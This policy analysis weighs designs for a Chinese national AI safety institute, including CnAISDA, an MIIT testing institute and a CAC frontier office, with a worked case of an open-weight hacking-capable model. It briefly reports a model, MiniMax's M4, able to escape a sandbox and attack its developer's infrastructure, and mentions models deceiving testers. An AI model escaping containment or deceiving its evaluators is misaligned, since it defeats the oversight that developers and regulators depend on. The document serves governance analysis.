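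India's spending is very low. When the government approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024, it set aside about 205 million rupees (roughly $2.5 million) over five years for everything under "safe and trusted AI", or about 0.2 percent of the mission's budget. This allocation predates India's institute and may have risen since, but the original amount would pay for less than two weeks of the British institute's work at its present budget.

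Members of a network differ in how independent they are. An Indian university can publish a critical paper more freely than a ministry can, although it may depend on the ministry for its next grant. France's cybersecurity agency is part of the national security system, so it will keep some findings secret. When members disagree, the result depends on whether the coordinating office has the expertise and authority to choose between them.

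CnAISDA is China's version of this model. The main difference is that CnAISDA has no publicly named department behind it, while two named offices steer the French network and a government programme runs the Indian one.

### An institute with a host: Singapore and South Korea

Singapore's AI Safety Institute is part of Nanyang Technological University. The government founded the university's Digital Trust Centre in 2022 with S$50 million to study technologies such as privacy protection, and made it the national AI safety institute in May 2024. The institute therefore started with researchers, offices and a budget, and Singapore didn't need to pass a law to create it.

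The institute develops tests and researches how to make AI systems safer, while a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, handles policy and works with companies. The S$50 million was for the original centre, so it doesn't measure what Singapore now spends on frontier AI. But Singapore's leading part in the international network's joint tests shows that a small institute can still matter abroad.

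South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state-funded laboratory. The government planned to expand it to about 30 people and linked it with a group of companies, universities and research bodies. Its staff evaluate models, study risks and take part in international work.

The South Korean institute has a firmer legal basis than the American centre because the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for a national AI safety research institute. The Act also requires developers to assess and reduce risks from models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The science ministry enforces these duties, and the institute supplies technical knowledge. An institute within a host institution can therefore have a formal legal basis, and a government can keep its testers separate from its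 regulators while linking their work in law.

A host organisation gives an institute some distance from daily politics, but it may have its own interests. Universities reward publication, which can conflict with keeping dangerous results secret. A public laboratory may develop the same technology that its safety team is supposed to criticise.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, the closest Chinese equivalent, has this second problem because it also builds large models. Unlike the two foreign institutes, it has not been chosen by the national government to do this work for the whole country. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is in a similar position, though it is backed by a city government.

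### How the map of Chinese counterparts has changed

Elmgren and Guest's survey for the think tank IAPS is the best-known attempt to match Chinese bodies with foreign AI safety institutes. IAPS's summary, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, sorts the five most promising Chinese bodies by the work they do. It compares them with the British and American institutes as they were in 2024, so its descriptions of both the Chinese bodies and the foreign institutes now need correcting.

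| Chinese body | Recommended in 2024 for | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Evaluations | It has added frontier risks to its tests and joined CnAISDA |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Research, evaluations and international cooperation | It has published a framework for frontier risks and tested 18 models against it |
| TC260 | Standards | It has set up an AI safety working group and reached version 3.0 of its framework |
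| Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | International cooperation | It now publicises CnAISDA's meetings and speaks about its role |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | International cooperation | It has launched a testing platform, FlagSafe, and is under American export restrictions |

The biggest change is CnAISDA, which IAPS called China's "official" counterpart to the institutes in a note added in August 2025. "Official" accurately describes its role abroad, but the word could suggest a government agency with staff and a legal mandate, which CnAISDA is not.

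Two of the recommendations are now too narrow or too cautious. IAPS valued BAAI mainly for bringing Chinese and foreign scientists together, but with FlagSafe it now also belongs among the testing bodies. IAPS also found few examples of international work by Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has since become more active through CnAISDA.

CAICT has also changed what it tests. IAPS described CAICT's early platform, Fangsheng, as checking for gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". The closest it came to testing for loss of control was apparently checking whether a model appealed for rights of its own, which would not detect a model copying itself to another server. In 2025 CAICT added a category for frontier risks, which is a clear improvement.

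IAPS also named two standards groups that might become useful partners later: TC28/SC42, a national committee on AI standards, and CESA, an electronics standards association. Neither had done enough comparable work in 2024 for IAPS to recommend it. TC260 has since strengthened its lead on safety, so a foreign institute interested in standards would still do best to start with TC260.

The American side has changed at least as much. In 2024, a Chinese tester could read the American institute's methods and expect to read its results, but by November 2026 no new results were available.

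## What would China gain and lose under each model?

China could get the most testing capacity from an institute under its industry ministry, MIIT, and the most power over AI releases from a dedicated office in its internet regulator, the CAC. Neither would do the other's job well. A stronger CnAISDA would be quick to set up and easy for foreigners to deal with, but it would still have little power at home.

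All of these designs have to deal with what Asia Society calls the "expertise-authority gap". In China, as in the United States, the people who know how to test a frontier model are usually not the ones who can stop its release. A national institute would have to either give testers some authority over releases or provide a regulator with staff who can test models.

### Who has proposed a national institute?

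Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang have called for a Chinese institute and for national testing capacity, and Fu Ying and Xue Lan have backed national authorities for AI incidents. In these requests, they describe the work but do not name a ministry to run it, and no senior official appears to have named one either.

The party's 2024 call for an AI safety supervision system also left the choice of agency open. Singer and colleagues found one provincial official, from Jiangsu, who argued in the People's Daily that this goal should include research on "frontier safety technology", which goes well beyond controlling what chatbots say.

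The political mood will affect which design the leadership accepts. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a cycle in which China's leaders favour growth when they think the country is behind in technology, and tighten control when they feel strong. A voluntary testing institute suits periods of growth better than a regulator's office, which suits periods of control. Singer and colleagues add that a major AI incident could quickly turn attention from innovation to risk, so a design that suits only the present mood may not last.

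### A stronger CnAISDA

The government could give CnAISDA a secretariat, a budget and the right to assign official tests to some of its members. Asia Society comes close to proposing this. It hopes that talks with the United States will push Beijing to concentrate frontier testing in an "empowered subset" of CnAISDA's members, because the Americans would otherwise struggle to identify their technical counterparts.

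China would gain a working body within months, without a new law, and foreign institutes already know the people involved. But according to Singer and colleagues, one attraction of a network was that the government did not have to pick a winner. Giving three members the official tests would make CnAISDA useful, but it would also mean picking winners. The other five would then have less reason to stay, and the network could break up. Even if the members accepted the reform, the chosen testers could still only advise.

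### A testing institute under a ministry

To copy Britain, China would put a testing institute inside a ministry. MIIT is the obvious choice because it already supervises CAICT and a second institute that is building a safety benchmark. The science ministry has fewer ties to the industry, which would make its institute more independent but probably less able to get access to unreleased models. The scientists' call for national testing capacity fits this design best, although they named no ministry.

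The institute's first problem would be getting access to AI developers. Asia Society finds that CnAISDA seems to have good relations with the leading Chinese laboratories, but sees no sign that Chinese testers work as closely with developers as the American centre has. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, as Anthropic has advocated, though its standards allow developers to commission outside assessments, according to The Straits Times. A new institute would therefore probably start by testing whatever companies chose to show it.

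The main drawback of putting the institute under MIIT is that its safety work could conflict with the ministry's other duties. An official who rated an Alibaba model as high-risk would report to a minister whose job includes helping companies like Alibaba grow. The minister could ask for another month of tests, which would have the same effect as suppressing the report if the model were released in the meantime.

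### TC260 and CAICT together

China could leave CAICT and TC260 where they are and formally connect them, so that CAICT runs the tests and TC260 turns the results into standards. Elmgren and Guest recommended both bodies to foreign institutes, but as separate partners rather than parts of one national institute.

The two would fit together quite well. In version 3.0 of its framework, TC260 sets out principles for grading AI risks and calls for a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can try new systems under supervision. Someone with technical staff would have to make both work. The framework also draws red lines around some ways of downloading and using open models, as the state television interview *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* points out, and a tester could help check compliance.

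One weakness is that TC260 works slowly. It took about 18 months to turn its first draft of the chatbot requirements into a national standard, and frontier models change much faster than that. It published an interim technical document after four months, and that format would be better for tests of hacking or biology. A second problem is that companies help TC260 write its documents. Their engineers know the technology best, but developers would be helping to write tests that their own models have to pass. CAICT and TC260 also answer to different agencies, MIIT and the CAC, so any serious disagreement between them would become a dispute between those agencies.

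### An office inside a regulator

The CAC could set up an office for frontier models, much as the European Commission has done. No Chinese official seems to have proposed this in public. The closest suggestion comes from the legal scholar Zhou Hui, who proposed letting the State Council suspend dangerous AI systems. The State Council would need an office to advise it on when to use that power.

The CAC has better access to the top of the party than any testing body. Asia Society notes that its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department, and that Cai Qi, who is in effect Xi's chief of staff, has influence over the commission above the CAC. A warning from the CAC could reach the leadership quickly.

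However, the same connections would encourage the office to focus on political content and would deter foreign institutes. The CAC would also need a new legal power, because its rules cover services, not published weights. The podcast Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* explains that hardly anyone can run a trillion-parameter model at home, so regulators should watch the businesses that run it for other people. This reasoning makes sense for a chatbot that might harm a vulnerable user, but it is less convincing for hacking, because a criminal group can rent the computers it needs to run the model.

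### A state laboratory with national rank

Shanghai AI Laboratory has published the broadest frontier tests in China, so the government could name it the national institute, as Singapore did with a university centre. China would get experienced researchers and a ready-made set of risk thresholds. But the laboratory also builds models, so it would sometimes have to judge competitors' products. Moving its safety team into a separate legal body would reduce this conflict of interest, but the team would lose some contact with the people who understand the models best.

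The choice of city would cause trouble too, because Shanghai and Beijing would each have a good claim. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) as the anchors of their cities' AI industries, and counts the heads of both among the Chinese scientists who speak out most on safety. No outside analyst seems to have made a detailed case for either city. BAAI would be an awkward choice for international work while it remains under American export restrictions.

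### The security agencies

The Ministry of State Security or the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, could also do the testing. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, expressed worries about foreign AI in an article reported by China Daily. Those worries would be a reason for his ministry to test American models as well as Chinese ones, though he did not ask in the article for an institute there.

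Both ministries have cyber specialists and presumably secure buildings. The Ministry of Public Security already oversees the protection of company networks. Asia Society suggests that China's civilian testers lack the links to these ministries needed to test models under classified conditions, so even a civilian institute might want to borrow a secure laboratory from one of the ministries.

China would lose most technical cooperation with foreign institutes, since few would share their methods with an intelligence service. The service would also have a conflict of interest. If a model finds an unknown flaw in a widely used American router, the service may prefer to exploit it quietly, while a safety institute would want the manufacturer to fix it. The American National Security Agency, which now helps test models, has the same conflict because it both attacks and defends networks.

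### Would binding powers make developers less open?

A body that can block a release gives developers a reason to hide bad results from it. Some evidence from China supports this. Digitimes reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek had quietly tested its models for frontier risks without releasing the details. Experts told the outlet that Chinese companies are discreet about AI risks because the authorities are vigilant and the companies fear losing the market's confidence. American companies publish such results partly to help them raise money.

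However, the DeepSeek story relies on unnamed sources, and a company may keep quiet to protect its sales, whoever regulates it. Chinese developers have also become more open without any loosening of the CAC's powers. In December 2026, DeepSeek published conditions for releasing its most capable models (TechNode, 2026, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*). The same month, MiniMax announced M4, a model with 2.7 trillion parameters. The company disclosed that M4 could combine several flaws to escape a sandbox and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*), which few companies would volunteer if they expected to be punished for it.

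A voluntary system does not guarantee openness. AI Frontiers judged in October 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

The conflict is more likely to affect raw findings than published policies. A developer may be willing to describe its safety committee but hesitate to give the CAC a log in which its model deceives a tester. A legal duty to disclose would get the regulator little beyond the documents on its list. Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and removes the names before it shares the lessons. China could likewise let developers report near misses to a testing institute and reserve the CAC's powers for planned releases that fail a defined test.

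### Can a body with deep testing capacity share its work abroad?

An institute can tell foreigners less as it learns more about building weapons or breaking into networks. The United States, for example, keeps its benchmark for hacking ability secret, and a public threshold could reveal how well its security agencies attack and defend networks.

But a body that keeps its tests secret can still share some of the protections it develops. Since April 2024, the American nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting. They also worked with Anthropic on a filter for dangerous nuclear questions, and an industry group is sharing the method with other developers, according to Asia Society.

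China and the United States both want to keep nuclear and biological weapons away from third parties, so Asia Society thinks these subjects may be easier to start with than hacking, which each government accuses the other of doing. China's civilian testers can now talk fairly freely because they probably hold few secrets. An institute that handled dangerous material would need one team for that work and another to meet foreigners, with clear rules about what the first may pass to the second.

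### Does a body built for foreign contact lack power at home?

CnAISDA is the clearest evidence of this tension, since it meets foreign institutes but cannot require anything of Chinese developers. China's official negotiators have a similar problem. Asia Society notes that the foreign and commerce ministries can take part in AI talks but can't direct the military, the security services or the economic planners. Some of the most influential officials in Chinese AI policy may rarely meet Americans.

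Still, a body can work with foreign counterparts and be strong at home. The CAC leads China's digital policy dialogue with Singapore, and the European AI Office can fine companies and belongs to the international network of institutes. CnAISDA is weak because its founders gave it only a foreign role. China could correct this by sending people from the CAC and a testing body to the same meetings. Asia Society will watch whether Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing institute, joins the Chinese team for the American talks. He would add expertise, but the team would still need someone with authority.

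### A worked case: an open-weight model that can hack

Suppose a Chinese developer plans to publish the weights of a new model in 14 days. Its testers then find that the model can take over a simulated company network in six of ten attempts.

This is close to what has already happened. Ma reports that MiniMax restricted some of M4's abilities in the public version and offered them separately to a small group of "compliant domestic research institutions". MiniMax seems to have made the decision itself.

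DeepSeek now has a written procedure for such cases. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek issues AI risk policy; its strongest models face stricter review before open release"), describes how it works. DeepSeek tests every model it plans to publish without the safeguards that protect its online service, because those do not travel with the weights. It looks at cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area it compares the model with others and assigns one of three levels:

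- **L1:** the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish it after the normal safety tests.
- **L2:** it matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the closed frontier models. DeepSeek must also analyse how close it comes to a red line, and an internal committee must approve the release.
- **L3:** it matches or beats the frontier models. DeepSeek can publish the weights only if it has recorded a sufficient safety margin below the red line.

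If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). The hacking result in this example roughly matches the best American models' result in the British and American test, so DeepSeek would probably choose L3.

The developer in the example has no such policy. What happens next depends on the national design. The CAC column assumes a new law that requires notice before a developer publishes weights.

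| | Stronger CnAISDA | Testing institute under MIIT | Frontier office in the CAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of it? | Any member the developer decides to tell | The institute, if it has an agreement with the developer | The CAC, because the law requires notice |
| Who tests the model? | Two or three members | The institute's own staff | CAICT or another tester working for the CAC |
| Who can delay the release? | Only the developer | Only the developer, though MIIT can press it | The CAC |
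| Who tells foreign governments? | CnAISDA can alert foreign institutes if officials agree; the foreign ministry tells governments | The institute can alert its counterparts; the foreign ministry tells governments | The foreign or commerce ministry, on the CAC's advice |

With a stronger CnAISDA, testing could start almost immediately if the developer phoned on the first day. CAICT might then rate the risk as medium while Shanghai AI Laboratory put the model in its yellow zone. The secretariat would have to work out whether these ratings agreed and ask the developer to wait. If the developer refused, CnAISDA could only warn the CAC, which might be hearing of the model for the first time with two days left.

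An MIIT institute would probably produce a better report, since one team would run the tests and answer for the result. The developer would find it hard to ignore a request from its own ministry, even without a legal order. But if a rival planned to launch a similar model the following week, and the minister wanted a Chinese model at the top of the rankings, the ministry might ask for only a short delay or make no request at all.

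Only the CAC could reliably stop a developer from releasing the weights. Its weakness would be in testing, because a developer who knew that a bad result could block the release might submit a version that refuses hacking requests. The outside tester would have to know enough to insist on a version without safeguards, and 14 days would be tight if the CAC had to find the tester first.

Warning foreign governments would be difficult under all three designs. The planned Chinese-American incident channel might not apply, because no incident has happened yet. An early warning would help foreign companies strengthen their defences, but it would also tell foreign intelligence services that a strong hacking tool was about to become freely available. Chinese rules from 2021 also bar people who find unpublished software flaws from giving the details to any foreign organisation other than the product's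 maker. A Chinese tester could tell Google, but not the British institute, about a flaw in Chrome. A general warning about the model's abilities would probably be legal.

China would not gain much by staying silent, because foreigners can test the model once its weights are released, as the American centre has done with DeepSeek's. By issuing a warning two weeks before the release, Beijing would give up a little secrecy but might avoid a much more difficult conversation later.

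### Does China need a single institute?

There is a reasonable case for having no national institute. Chinese companies have started to restrict their own releases, and Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax have reportedly announced new limits. Liu Wei, of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Ma that these voluntary rules represent "a defining shift" towards a balance between innovation and security. Several competing testers may also notice problems that a single one would miss. Asia Society calls China's system "fragmented by design", with agencies that check one another's power. If China put all its testing in one institute and a ministry then took control of it, nobody else would be in a position to object.

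Because of these three tensions, a country that wants frank developers, secret tests and friendly foreign contacts may do better with three bodies than with one.

This case holds for testing, but it doesn't settle who decides. Under DeepSeek's policy, a company committee of at least seven people makes the decision. Its members come from management and from teams such as safety, law and products, and outside experts join only when the company thinks it necessary. 刘 notes that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep promises they wrote themselves when safety conflicts with profit.

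Another weakness of DeepSeek's levels is that they shift as other companies release models. Suppose DeepSeek used the 32-step British hacking test, with Kimi K3's average of 17 steps as the mark for open-weight models and the best American average of 28.5 as the frontier. A new DeepSeek model that averaged 20 steps would be in L2 and need the committee's approval. If a careless rival then published an open-weight model that averaged 27, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1 and no longer need approval, even though it would be just as good at hacking.

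DeepSeek could argue that publishing its model would add little harm because attackers would use a stronger model that is already available. That may often be true, but this reasoning lets the least careful developer in the world set the limit for everyone else, and a company competing with that developer has little reason to be the only one withholding its models. A fixed national threshold would solve this problem within China, though not abroad.

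China could keep its many testers and still name one office that must receive their results, decide by a deadline and explain its decision to the other agencies. No Chinese body does this work now. The office might need only a few dozen people, and it would not have to be called an institute.

### How do the options compare?

The ratings in the table are judgements that compare the options with one another, assuming each body gets modest new funding. "Coordination" means work with foreign institutes and governments, "speed" means how soon the body could start useful work, and "independence" means freedom from both industry and political influence.

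| Option | Standards | Testing | Coordination | Speed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger CnAISDA | Low: TC260 is not a member | Medium: members have skills but use different scales | High: foreign institutes already know it | High: it needs money and staff, not a law | Medium: universities add some distance, but two members belong to MIIT |
| Testing institute under MIIT | Medium: it could supply tests but not issue standards | High: it could take over CAICT's staff and add specialists | Medium: it would be a clear technical partner, but officials would control contacts | Medium: it must recruit and negotiate access | Low: MIIT also promotes the industry |
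| TC260 with CAICT | High: testers and drafters would work together | Medium: CAICT is good on code but thin on biology | Medium: both suit technical exchanges, but neither speaks for the state | Medium: interim documents take months, national standards longer | Low: developers help to write the standards |
| Frontier office in the CAC | High: it could make a test compulsory in practice | Low: it would have to borrow testers at first | Low: its censorship role puts off foreign institutes | Low: it needs a new power over weights | Medium: it is further from industry but very close to the party |
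| State laboratory with national rank | Low: it can propose thresholds but not issue them | High: Shanghai has the broadest published tests | Medium: it publishes its work, but has no mandate to speak for China | Medium: the staff exist, but rival cities could delay a choice | Low: it builds models itself |
| Security agencies | Low: companies can't follow secret tests | Medium: they probably have strong cyber skills, but there is little public evidence on other risks | Low: foreign testers would fear espionage | Medium: they have facilities but few visible ties to AI testers | Low: they may want to use the flaws they find |
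| No single institute | Medium: TC260 would carry on, without a fixed threshold for severe risks | Medium: there are many testers, but nobody reconciles their results | Low: foreigners would still have to find out who can decide | High: there is nothing new to set up | Medium: testers can check one another, but developers decide on releases |
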